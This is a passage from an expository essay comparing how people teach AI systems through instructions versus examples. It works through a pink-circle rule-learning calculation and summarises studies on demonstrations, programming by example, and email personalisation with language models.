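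Demonstrations could have been useful. Beierling and colleagues report that a strategy combining them with other feedback could teach the task in fewer than 20 movements, while participants with all the options needed about 18 attempts on average just to get their first success. The two figures measure different things. Few participants can have known what a good strategy would achieve, so their choice doesn't show that they would accept worse results to avoid demonstrating. Beierling and Vollmer suggest that demonstrating may have seemed unnecessary or like too much effort. It may well have been unnecessary at first, because the researchers had started the robot with a poor demonstration that already contained the basic swing. Participants could also go back to a saved stroke with one click, which had the same effect on the learning algorithm as a new demonstration.

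The minigolf players avoided examples even though they couldn't use words instead. If people sometimes choose a button or a slider over demonstrations, they may also choose typed instructions because these take less work, rather than because they like using language.

The order in which people use the two methods also varies between studies. In *Uncovering Patterns in Humans that Teach Robots through Demonstrations and Feedback* (2024), 58 people taught a simulated arm to reach for targets, dividing a limited budget between demonstrations and ratings of the robot's attempts. They tended to give ratings earlier than demonstrations, whereas the drone teachers gave most of their feedback at the end. The tasks and interfaces differed in too many ways to say why.

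Experiments that do offer language often do not let people demonstrate. For *NatSGD* (Shrestha, Zha and colleagues, 2024), 18 people used speech and gestures to direct a simulated kitchen robot, giving 1,143 commands for jobs such as cutting onions and boiling water. They could point at a vegetable or tell the robot to chop it, but they could not chop it themselves, so the commands cannot show whether they would have preferred to demonstrate.

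## What an instruction settles and what an example settles

An instruction can cover every case at once, but only if the listener understands it as the speaker meant it. An example settles the case it shows but usually fits several rules. Neither is better in itself, and a small invented case shows what makes one the better choice.

### Sixteen possible rules

Suppose some objects come in three colours (pink, yellow and blue) and three shapes (circle, square and triangle), and a speaker wants a listener to pick out the pink circles. A rule for picking objects can require one of the three colours or allow any colour, which makes four options. There are also four options for shape, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 possible rules, ranging from "pink circles" to "everything".

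She starts by showing a pink circle and marking it yes. Four rules fit: "pink circles", "anything pink", "any circle" and "everything". Next she marks a pink square no, which rules out "anything pink" and "everything". Finally she marks a yellow circle no, which rules out "any circle". If the listener guesses evenly among the rules that still fit, his chance of being right rises like this:

| Examples so far | Rules that fit | Chance of guessing right |
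|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 1/16 |
| Pink circle, yes | 4 | 1/4 |
| Pink square, no | 2 | 1/2 |
| Yellow circle, no | 1 | 1 |

The speaker could instead say "pink circles". If listeners always understood, she would never need an example. But suppose this listener understands with probability 0.7, perhaps because he is unsure whether salmon counts as pink or an oval as a circle. The instruction then works better than two examples (0.7 against 0.5) but worse than three (0.7 against 1).

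Most of the benefit of examples comes from the last one. The pink circle raises the chance of success by 3/16, the pink square by 1/4 and the yellow circle by 1/2. A speaker who tries two examples, sees that her instruction did better and goes back to words has judged correctly from what she saw, but with a third example, the examples would have done better. Whether examples work better than instructions in practice therefore depends largely on whether users supply enough of them.

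### Counting the cost

Examples also take effort. Let *V* be the value of getting the rule across, *w* the cost of writing the instruction and *e* the cost of each example. On average the instruction is worth 0.7*V* − *w*, and three examples are worth *V* − 3*e*. The instruction is the better choice when

$$0.7V - w > V - 3e, \qquad \text{or} \qquad 3e - w > 0.3V$$

The left side is the effort that the instruction saves, and the right side is the value that misunderstandings cost.

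Suppose getting the rule across saves the speaker 20 minutes of corrections, and the instruction takes one minute to write. The instruction is the better choice only if three examples take more than seven minutes, or about 2 minutes 20 seconds each. Clicking "yes" or "no" on objects already on the screen takes seconds, so examples are clearly better there. Composing three sample conversations for a cooking chatbot could take far longer than seven minutes.

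The value of a good result also varies. Someone with a passing question for a chatbot might lose only a minute to a bad answer, so writing three examples to avoid one would be silly. The manager sorting support emails will use her specification thousands of times, so even an afternoon of labelling may be worthwhile.

The figure 0.7 depends on the listener. If he understood 95% of instructions, the right side of the condition would fall to 0.05*V*, and in the 20-minute case the instruction would be the better choice whenever an example took more than 40 seconds. As AI models get better at following plain requests, it makes sense for people to give fewer examples, even if examples work as well as before.

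### What the calculation leaves out

The speaker chose her examples perfectly. If she had followed the pink circle with a yellow square marked no, she would have ruled out only the rule "everything". If she shows the pink circle and then labels two of the other eight kinds of object at random, those two labels identify the rule only one time in seven. With these three examples, the listener guesses right about 54% of the time, less often than with the instruction.

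Real cases also have more than two attributes. With ten attributes of three values each, there are more than a million possible rules, and one example marked yes still leaves 1,024. A skilled speaker could still settle "pink circles" with four examples: a pink circle, a second pink circle that differs from the first in every other respect, the pink square and the yellow circle. A speaker who uses whatever examples are at hand may need many more. Support emails differ in length, tone, topic and much else, and the manager's instruction rules out tone as a factor with the words "whatever its tone".

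The calculation also treats every misunderstanding as a total failure, but a listener who takes "pink circles" to mean "anything pink" still sorts seven of the nine kinds of object correctly. Whether that is good enough depends on how often the other two kinds appear and how much the mistakes matter.

Above all, the speaker need not choose between the two forms. Suppose that a misunderstood instruction is equally likely to come across as any of the other 15 rules, and that a listener who sees an example contradict what he understood guesses evenly among the rules that fit the examples. His chances of success are then:

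| Number of examples | Examples alone | Instruction and examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

People who misunderstand an instruction in practice are more likely to infer a rule similar to the intended one, so the most useful example to add is one that a listener with a likely misreading would get wrong. A pink square, unlike a pink circle, would expose a listener who heard "anything pink".

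### Pink circles in a real game

In *Show or Tell?*, Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020) tested people on a similar problem. In their online game, a learner had eight seconds to steer a robot around a screen and collect objects worth between −10 and 10 points. Circles earned points and squares lost them, with the amount depending on colour, while triangles were worth nothing. The best objects were pink circles for half the players and yellow circles for the rest.

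Learners saw the colours and shapes but not the values. A teacher who did see the values watched each of ten rounds and then helped, either by typing messages or by replaying the round while the learner watched. Some teachers could also see the learner's colours and shapes, while others saw only the values. The analysis covered 164 pairs, whose average total scores were:

| | Teacher saw colours and shapes | Teacher saw only values |
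|---|---|---|
| Chat | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstration | 98 | 105 |

Players with no teacher also averaged 59, so on average chat did not help when the teacher could not see what the learner saw. The two demonstration scores are close, given how widely individual scores varied.

The messages show why chat failed. Teachers who saw the colours and shapes could state a rule, for example that pink was worth a lot. The others had to refer to places on the screen or to the learner's own moves, as in "first one was -7", which was little help in the next round because the objects had moved. Demonstrators did not need to name anything. People teaching a robot may be in a similar position, since they often cannot tell which features its sensors detect.

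Learners earned nearly equal scores, 100 and 98, but differed in what they knew. When a demonstrator collects a pink circle, the learner cannot tell whether the colour, the shape, or both made it worth collecting. Sumers and colleagues estimated from the last three rounds which features each learner was acting on. Learners who had watched demonstrations tended to favour circles in general, while only those who had chatted with a teacher who shared their view gave pink circles their proper weight. Teachers conveyed this more specific concept in words, but they often left out other useful facts. Many named the best objects immediately and mentioned only later, or never, that triangles were worthless.

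### Complicated rules and fine differences

In the pink-circle game, chat and demonstration did equally well as long as the teacher and learner shared a view. *Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023), a later paper with almost the same title, found that language did better relative to demonstration as the rule got more complicated. The objects varied in colour, shape and whether they were filled or hollow, making eight kinds, each worth plus or minus one point. In the easiest version, one feature decided the value, so all blue objects might be good. A harder rule was "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes". After ten rounds, learners stated the value of each kind.

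Across 208 pairs, learners taught in words gave more correct answers than those taught by demonstration, and their advantage grew as the rules became more complex. Learners taught by demonstration tended to infer a rule that was too simple. For instance, a learner who sees the teacher collect mostly triangles may conclude that all triangles are good and nothing else is.

A second experiment, with 284 pairs, again hid the features from some teachers. This badly hurt teaching in words but had little effect on demonstration. The teachers who wrote messages could still have conveyed everything, and one did list the value of every object in every round, but most found this too laborious. With the harder rule, demonstrators found the game easy while their learners found it difficult. People who judge a form of teaching by how easy it is for the teacher may therefore not notice how much work it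 leaves for the learner.

Sumers and colleagues tested only rules built from a few clear-cut features and did not let learners ask questions. They point out that people commonly teach music, dance, sports and cooking by demonstration, even though these fields have plenty of specialised vocabulary.

Words also do less well when the difference is a matter of degree. In *A Picture is Worth 7.17 Words* (Moskvichev, Tikhonov and Steyvers, 2019), 101 people learned to sort drawings of fish into two categories, then prepared three lessons each: one in words, one in examples and one using both. The researchers varied how many features differed between fish and how similar the two categories looked. Half the students scored 93% or better, so the researchers could not tell the lessons apart by score and instead measured how much material the teachers had produced.

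When the categories looked alike, teachers wrote longer explanations but did not use significantly more examples. When the fish varied in more ways, they used more examples but did not write significantly more. These results fit the calculation above, where extra attributes multiply the rules an example leaves open but need not lengthen the instruction. They also suggest why participants in the comment-filter study struggled to describe the line between a threat and a harmless use of "shoot". Moskvichev's dissertation, *Language-Based Learning* (2022), illustrates the problem with categories that depend on how far a mouth is open. It is easy to show a mouth that is open just too wide, but hard to say exactly how wide that is.

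The title of the 2019 paper comes from dividing the average length of a lesson in words, about 35 words, by the average number of examples in a lesson without words, about five. At that rate, an example saves effort if it takes less work to make than seven words take to write. But the rate comes from one task, and drawing a fish with a few adjustable features is much less work than inventing a customer's email.

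### Doing a task and showing it

People often produce examples while doing their work, without meaning to teach anybody. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026; first published in 2016) compared such examples with ones meant to teach, in two experiments with 60 people each.

In the first, participants moved across a grid with three possible goals. Some only had to reach the correct goal, while others had to show a partner where it was. A person could reach a goal at the upper right by going right and then up, or up and then right. Going up first reveals the destination sooner, because going right first could also lead to the goal at the lower right. For two of the goals, the researchers counted how often people took the more revealing route. Out of three attempts at each goal, participants who were showing a partner took that route 1.82 times on average, compared with 1.05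 times for those who only had to reach the goal.

In the second experiment, participants crossed a grid of coloured tiles and had to avoid the colours that lost them points. People doing the task took efficient routes, while people demonstrating it made detours over several safe colours and sometimes went back and forth between them. The demonstrators returned to tiles they had already visited 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the others, and won just as many points.

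Ho and colleagues describe the difference mathematically. Let *R* be the goal or set of rewards that the teacher has in mind and *j* a route. An observer who assumes that the person is only doing the task infers *R* by Bayes' rule:

$$P_{\text{obs}}(R \mid j) = \frac{P_{\text{do}}(j \mid R)\,P(R)}{\sum_{R'} P_{\text{do}}(j \mid R')\,P(R')}$$

A person who is showing the task favours routes that make this inference come out right:

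$$P_{\text{show}}(j \mid R) \propto P_{\text{obs}}(R \mid j)^{\alpha}$$

The larger *α* is, the more strongly the teacher prefers the most revealing route. The speaker chose the pink square and the yellow circle on the same principle, because they ruled out the remaining alternatives.

The researchers also gave the routes to a standard algorithm that infers people's goals from their actions. It recovered the true rewards better from routes meant to teach than from routes meant only to complete the task, even though it wasn't designed to learn from a teacher. The value of a set of examples therefore depends on more than its size. A recording of a support worker clearing her inbox may teach a system less than one in which she deliberately opens two similar emails and treats them differently.

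People do not always go to this trouble. In the 2020 collecting game, demonstrators knew that their own scores did not count, so they could have picked up a bad object to teach something. Most instead played as well as they could, and 75% of demonstrations in the second experiment of the 2023 paper earned the highest possible score. One reason may be the eight-second limit, which left little time for a detour. The chosen examples in the 16-rule case are the best a teacher could do, and many real teachers will do worse.

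When people do have time to design an example, they can be good at it. In *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples*, Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 151 people to make a necklace of ten orange and green beads that would teach three short patterns. Suppose the patterns are 000, 11 and 001, where 0 and 1 stand for the two colours. The necklaces 0000000111 and 0001100011 both contain all three. The first also fits 13 wrong sets of patterns, so a learner guessing evenly among the sets that fit would be right one time in 14. The second fits 46 wrong sets, which lowers the chance to one in 47. Teachers tended to make simple necklaces, which usually fit fewer wrong sets, and a separate group of 295 learners did better with simple ones.

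Those learners did best with necklaces made by people, better than with necklaces from a mathematical model designed to pick informative examples. Ham and colleagues suggest that teachers and learners share expectations that the model did not include, such as reading a necklace from left to right. Like an instruction, an example can rely on a convention that the teacher and learner both know.

A listener may also think about how the speaker chose an example. Suppose he assumes that she picked at random among the objects that fit her rule. A pink circle then counts in favour of narrow rules, because a speaker who meant "everything" would have shown one only one time in nine. The chance that the rule is "pink circles" becomes

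$$\frac{1}{1 + \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{9}} = \frac{9}{16} \approx 0.56$$

instead of 1/4. A second pink circle raises it to 0.81, which is better than the instruction, although it would add nothing for a listener who guesses evenly. The same reasoning can mislead. In an illustration from Ho and colleagues, a teacher who wants to convey "even numbers" and shows 2 three times will probably convey "the number 2". Showing 2, 18 and 202 works better.

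### Teachers who do not know the task well

The teachers discussed so far knew the rule. *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (Yu, Goodman and Mu, 2023) simulated teachers who knew less. The study trained pairs of small neural networks, a teacher and a student, on a game in which each colour and each shape was worth a certain number of points. The teacher knew the values, and the student had to choose the best of three objects. Some teachers sent ten symbols from a vocabulary of 80, whose meanings the pair developed during training. Others sent two demonstrations, each showing three objects and the one the teacher would choose.

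With three colours and three shapes, as in the 16-rule case, demonstration worked better than language on sets of values that the pair had not seen in training. As the researchers increased the number of colours and shapes to six each, demonstration got steadily worse, while language continued to work well. Demonstration's advantage in the simplest game may partly reflect a lack of practice, since that game has only 36 possible sets of values. On sets they had seen, pairs using language did as well as pairs using demonstration, which suggests that the language pairs had memorised those sets instead of learning something more general.

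The researchers then weakened the teachers by training pairs on fewer sets of values. With only 5% of the possible sets, students who received demonstrations did no better than chance, while those who received messages still did well above chance. In the run that Yu and colleagues examined, the weak language teacher used just two different messages. These must have conveyed something rougher than the exact values, such as which colours tended to be good. A poor teacher can still convey a useful generalisation, but its demonstrations come from its own play and may show bad choices.

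The result shows that language can be more robust than examples even without the conventions of English. It doesn't predict how well a person and a chatbot will communicate, because these networks invented their own language and trained together.

People can also pass on what they know in words without passing on the examples they learned it from. In *The First Crank of the Cultural Ratchet* (Chopra, Tessler and Goodman, 2019), each teacher studied 50 labelled drawings of creatures and then explained the rule to a student in a chat. On new drawings, students were on average only 5.3 percentage points less accurate than their teachers. The explanations took about 57 seconds less than studying the drawings, although some of the study time may have been wasted because teachers had to click on all 50.

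The students also inherited their teachers' mistakes. Their answers were closer to their own teacher's than to those of other people who had taught the same rule. Chopra and colleagues found odd phrasing where students fell furthest behind. One teacher, for example, used "like a worm" to mean that a bug had no wings. In the 16-rule case, the 0.7 depends on whether the speaker has worked out the rule and found the ordinary word for it.

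### Words and examples together

In *How many observations is one generic worth?*, Tessler, Bridgers and Tenenbaum compared the effect of a general statement with that of examples. They introduced people to imaginary things such as "feps", a kind of bird. Some people read "Feps have white wings", while others watched a scientist deliberately point out the white wings on one to four feps. Everyone then estimated the chance that another fep would have white wings. The statement was about as convincing as two or three deliberate examples, and the statement and one example together were more convincing than the statement alone.

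The instruction in the 16-rule case was also worth between two and three examples, but the match is a coincidence. The 0.7 was an assumption, and Tessler and colleagues measured belief rather than accuracy. They also used feps that were all alike, and they note that a learner would need more examples, and more varied ones, for a broad category such as mammals.

Experiments on teaching categories also favour using both. Santa Fe Institute's *Sharing visual categories through language* summarises later work by Moskvichev and co-authors. When teachers could produce as much material as they liked, words and examples were equally effective, and using both worked best. When the researchers limited teachers to much less material, words were more reliable. We would expect this from the 16-rule case, since two examples leave more than one rule possible and a short instruction may not.

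The two forms can also make up for each other's weaknesses. In one simulation by Moskvichev and colleagues, a learner's accuracy was 0.53 with a verbal explanation, 0.76 with examples, and 1 with both. In their model, an explanation is a noisy message that usually arrives as the intended rule or one close to it. The explanation narrows the learner's choice to a few similar rules, and the examples pick out the right one.

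In *Instruction consisting of a rule and set of examples and nonexamples*, Williams and Roop (2025) found that people reliably learned new concepts from a rule accompanied by carefully selected cases, some that fit it and some that did not. Every participant received the rule and both kinds of cases, so the result does not show how much each part contributed.

It is less clear which form should come first. After the 2020 game, Sumers and colleagues suggested using demonstrations to convey the general behaviour and then language to correct specific points, though they did not test this. Participants in the comment-filter study did the reverse, writing a description and then adding examples when it stopped improving. One advantage of their order is that they added examples after seeing the filter's mistakes, so they knew which cases the description had failed to settle.

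## Lessons from programming by example

Someone typing into a chat window can use words, examples or both. Tools for programming by example usually accept only examples, so they show how people cope when they can't use words.

### Extracting surnames

Suppose a user has a spreadsheet column of full names and wants a column of surnames. She types "Lovelace" beside "Ada Lovelace" and asks the software to fill in the rest. The software searches for a program that copies part of each name, and that program must specify where to start and stop copying.

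Her example fits several starting points and several stopping points. The copy could start at the fifth character, the eighth character from the end, the second capital letter, the last capital letter, just after the first space or just after the last space. It could stop at the twelfth character, the end of the second word, the end of the last word or the end of the text. Any start can go with any stop, so 6 × 4 = 24 programs fit her example.

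Software that searches for programs in this way is called a synthesiser. *User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example* (Mayer, Soares and colleagues, 2015) explains that a synthesiser can save space by storing the starts and stops separately. In this example, it would store ten items instead of 24 programs. The saving matters because as many as 10³⁰ programs can fit a user's examples in a realistic tool. The synthesiser then ranks the programs and runs the top one.

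The user adds "Turing" beside "Alan Turing". This rules out programs that use the fifth character, the eighth from the end or the twelfth, leaving 4 × 3 = 12 programs. More names with two words and one capital letter in each will not narrow these down, because all 12 programs give the same answer for any such name.

Suppose the top-ranked program copies everything after the first space. For "Mary Ann Evans", it returns "Ann Evans". The user corrects this to "Evans", and the software switches to copying the last word. It then returns "Márquez" for "Gabriel García Márquez", although the surname is "García Márquez". None of the original 24 programs gets both names right. A more elaborate program could treat the two names differently, but nothing in the spacing or capitals shows that Ann is a given name and García a surname.

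In a column of ten thousand names, the user might miss the mistake. Mayer and colleagues quote John Walkenbach, who wrote popular Excel textbooks, warning that Flash Fill may produce exceptions "that you don't notice unless you examine the results very carefully".

### Do people give enough examples?

In *Can Humans Teach Machines to Code?*, Hocquette, Langer and colleagues (2026) tested whether people without training in teaching machines choose examples that rule out wrong programs. They recruited 14 people with no background in computer science and 25 computer science students who did not specialize in machine learning or program synthesis. Each participant read a one-sentence description of each of six list operations and wrote up to ten examples to teach it to a computer. Participants saw one worked case but received no advice on choosing examples and no feedback.

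The researchers trained five synthesis systems on each person's examples, tested the resulting programs on 2,000 new cases and kept the best score. The baseline score was 50%. A specialist who knew how the systems worked also wrote a set of examples for each operation, and at least one system learned every operation perfectly from those sets.

For the task of checking whether a list is in ascending order, none of the 14 people without a computer science background gave enough examples for a perfect program, and only three of the 25 students did. Many came close, since seven of the 14 and ten of the 25 reached at least 90%. Average accuracy varied widely across the six operations:

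| Operation | No computer science background | Computer science students |
|---|---|---|
| Find the last element | 89% | 93% |
| Count the elements | 100% | 94% |
| Add a number to the end | 95% | 95% |
| Find the largest number | 96% | 79% |
| Drop the first *k* elements | 92% | 66% |
| Check for ascending order | 85% | 74% |

An average also limits how many sets can have been sufficient. If a share *s* of the sets led to perfect programs and no other set scored below 50%, the average *m* is at least 100*s* + 50(1 − *s*), so

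$$s \le \frac{m - 50}{50}$$

For the students teaching "drop the first *k* elements", this gives at most 32%, or eight of the 25. By contrast, all 14 people without a computer science background taught counting perfectly. Hocquette and colleagues conclude that people's examples are typically insufficient, which fits the ordering task but is too pessimistic for counting. The two groups did not differ significantly on any operation, despite the students' training.

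Participants failed because of the examples they chose, not because they gave too few. To teach "find the largest number", they gave between six and seven examples on average, while the specialist gave three. But the specialist's lists had 0, 12 and 14 elements, and at least three-quarters of the participants' lists had fewer than seven. Participants also favoured small numbers in tidy patterns. One taught ascending order with [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] and [0, 0, 0, 0, 1] as ordered lists, and [5, 4, 3, 2, 1] and [1, 0, 0, 0, 0] as unordered ones. From these, a system learned that a list is in order if its second number is at least as large as its first. The unordered list [1, 2, 9, 4] would have exposed the error.

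Another participant used two lists of four elements to teach "find the last element", and a system learned to return the fourth element. Some people also misread the task, and in 11 sets every example contained the same mistake, such as keeping the first *k* elements instead of dropping them. Even after the researchers removed faulty examples, average accuracy was below 100% for most operations. When the systems had only two examples, they did better with randomly generated lists than with lists from either group.

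Participants in the experiment never saw what the systems had learned, which made the task harder in one respect than ordinary use. A spreadsheet user sees "Ann Evans" and can correct it. The researchers had also asked participants for only as many examples as they thought necessary, which may have discouraged them from adding an odd case as a precaution.

### What frustrated users

Seeing a mistake helps only if the user can correct it. In *Why PBD Systems Fail*, Lau (2008) drew on three systems that learned from demonstrations and found that they were often hard to correct. One mistaken example could leave SMARTedit, a text editor, unable to make any prediction, so the user had to start again. Sheepdog, which learned to repair computer settings from recordings of experts, could be corrected only by recording another repair and retraining it. The system administrators it was meant for also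 couldn't read what it had learned, and they worried that a procedure might wipe a client's hard disk.

SMARTedit's users wanted to change its guesses directly, for instance by editing "set the font size to 12". They also complained about obscure wording such as "set the CharWeight to 1", which meant making text bold. The third system, CoScripter, showed its recorded web tasks as plain text that users could edit, but it could take a wrong step halfway through and still report success. Some users said finding the right script took longer than doing the job by hand. Lau's evidence is informal and includes no counts of users or complaints, so it doesn't show how common these problems were.

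Lee, Dugan and Bederson (2017), in *Towards Understanding Human Mistakes of Programming by Example*, counted the mistakes that inexperienced people online made when asked to break tasks into steps and give examples for each. Lee (2017), in *Toward Symbiotic Human-AI Interaction Focusing on Programming by Example*, reports 180 mistakes, 63 of them critical. Missing steps accounted for 92 and ambiguous examples for 29. Another 28 involved values that were inconsistent or that the tool could not handle.

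In 11 cases, people described a calculation with a formula where the tool needed an example of the result. Seven of these mistakes were critical, a higher proportion than for missing steps or ambiguous examples. Some people evidently try to describe a task even in a tool that accepts only examples, but such attempts made up 6% of the mistakes.

Lee also compared examples with direct specification, in which users built a program by choosing its operations. Sixteen amateur programmers used both methods on 13 small problems, such as filtering a list or extracting text from a web page. Neither method was consistently faster for the seven problems that needed one operation. For the six that needed more, examples were significantly faster, typically taking about half the time or less. One problem took 55 seconds on average with examples and 112 with direct specification.

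One participant saw no reason to type out the correct results of a task that was easy to program. Another preferred direct specification for large datasets because examples might produce a wrong program. That objection is reasonable even from someone who finished faster with examples, because speed on a small test is little evidence of accuracy across thousands of rows.

*Programming by Example*, by Santolucito, Goldman and colleagues (2018), found a similar split between speed and opinion. In the study, 27 IT professionals did three file-handling tasks by example and the same three in PowerShell, a conventional scripting language. They were faster on average with examples, significantly so on two tasks, but rated PowerShell more helpful. They had not seen their times when they gave the ratings, so they may not have known which method was faster. The study also did not define "helpful", and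 it compared examples with code, which is very different from a request in plain language.

### When an example cannot carry the correction

Programmers have a further reason for frustration, because they can often see which part of a program is wrong but have to invent an example to reject it. Peleg, Shoham and Yahav (2017), in *Programming Not Only by Example*, imagine a programmer who wants the most frequent pair of adjacent letters in a text. The synthesiser returns a program that picks the alphabetically first pair. The programmer can see that the operation "min" is the problem, but to reject it she needs a case like "xyzzzy", where the most frequent pair, "zz", comes last alphabetically.

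Even a well-chosen example may not permanently rule out an unwanted operation, because examples can only distinguish programs that give different outputs. A program that needlessly reverses a list twice gives the same output as one that leaves the list alone, so no example can rule out the two reversals.

Peleg and colleagues let 32 developers correct programs in three ways. One group could give only examples, another could only mark parts of the program to keep or remove, and a third could do both. A mark works like a short instruction, such as "do not use min". Most of the developers had never used Scala, the language of the programs. Counting every session, including those that people abandoned, the results were:

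| Allowed feedback | Median time per round, across three tasks | Sessions ending in a correct program |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 71–168 seconds | 28 of 33 |
| Marks only | 50–61 seconds | 18 of 27 |
| Both | 54–96 seconds | 24 of 32 |

Marks were quicker to give, but people needed more rounds, and total time did not differ significantly. The group that had only examples reached a correct program most often, although with so few sessions, the differences could be due to chance. People in this group were also irritated. One complained that the tool "insists on using take(5) no matter what I do", and many accepted programs that worked but contained useless operations.

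Developers who could both give examples and mark parts of a program gave about a third of their feedback as examples, and none used examples alone. Peleg and colleagues call this a strong preference for marks. The share probably exaggerates that preference, because a developer can mark several parts of one program with a few clicks, while each example needs a new input and its output. These developers also didn't know how well the examples-only group was doing, so they were not ignoring better results.

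Across 14 test problems, an expert who already knew the right program needed an average of 3 rounds with examples and 5.5 with marks. Examples can therefore be efficient for someone who knows which wrong programs to rule out.

### Questions from the software

A synthesiser can do some of that work by looking for inputs for which its candidate programs give different outputs. In the surname column, it could show the user "Mary Ann Evans" and offer a choice between "Evans" and "Ann Evans". The user would not have to think of the awkward name.

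Mayer and colleagues tested this idea with 29 people, nearly all with some programming experience, who extracted data from three text files. Each person used a different version of the tool for each file: a basic one, one that asked such questions, and one that showed the program in English and offered alternatives to choose from. People made fewer errors with the questions than with the basic tool (*p* = 0.01). The English descriptions also seemed to reduce errors, but the evidence was weaker (*p* = 0.06). Neither addition significantly changed how long the work took.

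Twenty-seven participants used the questions when they were available, while only 13 opened the English description. Participants rated the questions 5.4 out of 7 for usefulness and the descriptions 4.2. This surprised Mayer and colleagues, since earlier users had asked to see the programs. Apparently, people who like writing instructions don't always want to read instructions written by software. These results may overstate the tool's usefulness, however, because more than 50 other people started the study but didn't finish it.

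*Interactive Task and Concept Learning from Natural Language Instructions and GUI Demonstrations* (Li, Radensky and colleagues, 2019) describes PUMICE, a phone assistant that starts from words instead. Before building it, the team asked 58 people online how they would tell an assistant to do something that depended on a condition, such as playing different music at different times of day. The team presented the tasks mainly as pictures so that people would choose their own words.

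Among people who saw only the task, 33% used a vague or ambiguous concept, such as "daytime", compared with 9% of those who also saw a phone screen showing the relevant information. The screen gave the second group a concrete value to refer to, so they were more likely to write something like "before 7 pm". Seeing a concrete case can therefore improve a user's instruction even if the user never offers that case as an example.

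PUMICE prompts the user to explain any concept it does not recognise. If she says, "If it's hot, order a cup of Iced Cappuccino", PUMICE prompts her for a way to tell whether it is hot. She might answer that it is hot when the temperature is above 85 degrees Fahrenheit. If PUMICE has no way to find the temperature, she can open a weather app and point to the number. She can then demonstrate the coffee order in the Starbucks app. When she later says "if the oven is hot", PUMICE checks with her whether "hot" means the same thing as before.

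Ten people tried PUMICE on four tasks after a five-minute tutorial. Six had never programmed or had used only tools such as Excel functions. Everyone completed all four tasks, taking 19 to 25 minutes in total, and they rated its ease of use 6.2 out of 7 on average. One participant, however, doubted that teaching was worth the trouble for a task he could do "with 5 taps". Li and colleagues had no comparison group, and the tutorial had shown participants how to explain a concept and demonstrate it. The test therefore shows that people can follow a description with a demonstration when prompted by the software, but not that they would do so on their own or that the combination works better than words alone.

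### Bad tools or a hard job?

People may rely on words partly because earlier tools handled incomplete examples badly. SMARTedit could force users to start over, and Peleg and colleagues' synthesiser kept bringing back operations that users had tried to remove. Better tools helped. Mayer and colleagues' participants made fewer errors when the software chose the cases to ask about. *Small-Step Live Programming by Example* (2021) found that 13 programmers solved harder problems faster with a tool that let them change the values a program displayed. They preferred the tool to searching the web for some kinds of question, but they misjudged what it could do.

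But few people who type into a chatbot today have ever used SMARTedit or a research synthesiser, so bad memories of such tools cannot explain why most of them first chose words over examples. None of these studies tracked whether people who had a bad experience with examples later chose to use words instead.

The other explanation is that informative cases are hard to compose with any tool. Hocquette and colleagues' participants weren't using frustrating software, yet many still chose cases that failed to exclude an obvious wrong rule. Better feedback may not be enough to fix this. In a later experiment, Lee found that messages about users' mistakes had no significant effect on how many people finished or succeeded, though a high dropout rate makes that result hard to interpret.

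The evidence favours this second explanation, with the qualification that examples are often so hard to compose because they must rule out mistakes no human listener would make. A person who saw 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 marked as ordered and 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 marked as unordered would probably guess the rule immediately, but those examples were insufficient for a system that treated "compare the first two numbers" as an equally valid rule. Novices on the Excel forums could get by with one or two examples because experienced people were reading them.

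### What language models change

A language model can bring some of a human reader's background knowledge to the same examples. Suppose two rules fit a set of examples *E* equally well: *A*, "the whole list is in order", and *B*, "the second number is at least as large as the first". By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(B \mid E)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

The examples can't decide between *A* and *B*, so the choice depends on which rule was more plausible beforehand. A synthesiser that ranks short programs highly may choose *B*, while a model trained on text and code in which people often sort lists should favour *A*. If the model treats *A* as 50 times as plausible as *B*, it will give *A* a probability of 50/51, or about 98%, without a trickier example.

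Hocquette and colleagues included one language model among their five systems, a small version of DeepSeek-Coder-V2 from 2024. On the ordering task, no system, including this one, learned a perfect program from any of the 14 sets of examples written by people without a computer science background. They also cite Li and Ellis's finding that language models without special training struggled to infer programs from a few examples. Models have improved enormously since then, so we can't infer much from either result about how well the best current ones would do with those examples.

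The same knowledge makes words more effective. Hocquette and colleagues' participants each had to turn a clear sentence, such as "return the last element of that list", into a set of examples. A current model could work from the sentence itself. The spreadsheet user could ask for surnames, and the model would probably handle both Mary Ann Evans and Gabriel García Márquez correctly. Some of the people Li and colleagues questioned before building PUMICE expected an assistant to understand "weekend" and "sunset time", which a modern one can do without being taught.

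A model's background knowledge is less useful when the user wants something personal or unusual. It includes roughly what "heavy traffic" means, but not that one commuter wants to get up earlier whenever the drive will take more than 30 minutes. Background knowledge can also cause errors. Suppose an old company database files García Márquez under "Márquez" and the user needs her new column to match. The model may keep restoring "García" because it is part of the correct surname, so she will have to state the exception or give an example.

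## When examples steer better than words

People lose something by choosing words over examples only if examples would have worked better. The fairest test is to have the same people supply both, but few researchers have done this. In the comment-filter study, written prompts had a higher average F1 than labels, but the prompts went to a much more capable system. Examples worked better in two other studies, one on writing emails and the other on packing a box.

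### Emails in a person's own style

Shaikh, Lam and colleagues recruited 16 people for *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (2024). Many were PhD students used to prompting language models. Each participant named four email tasks, such as asking an adviser for feedback, and wrote two sample emails for each of two tasks. They could start from a GPT-4 draft, and often changed nearly half of it. They also wrote their own prompts and revised them after seeing the results.

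The researchers kept the other two tasks for testing. Five methods each produced an email for every test task, and the participant compared them in pairs without knowing which method had written which:

| How the AI produced the email | Comparisons won |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, given only the task | 27.3% |
| GPT-4, with the participant's own prompt | 46.9% |
| GPT-4, with the participant's sample emails in the prompt | 51.6% |
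| Mistral 7B, after ordinary fine-tuning on the sample emails | 55.5% |
| Mistral 7B, after training on the sample emails with DITTO | 68.8% |

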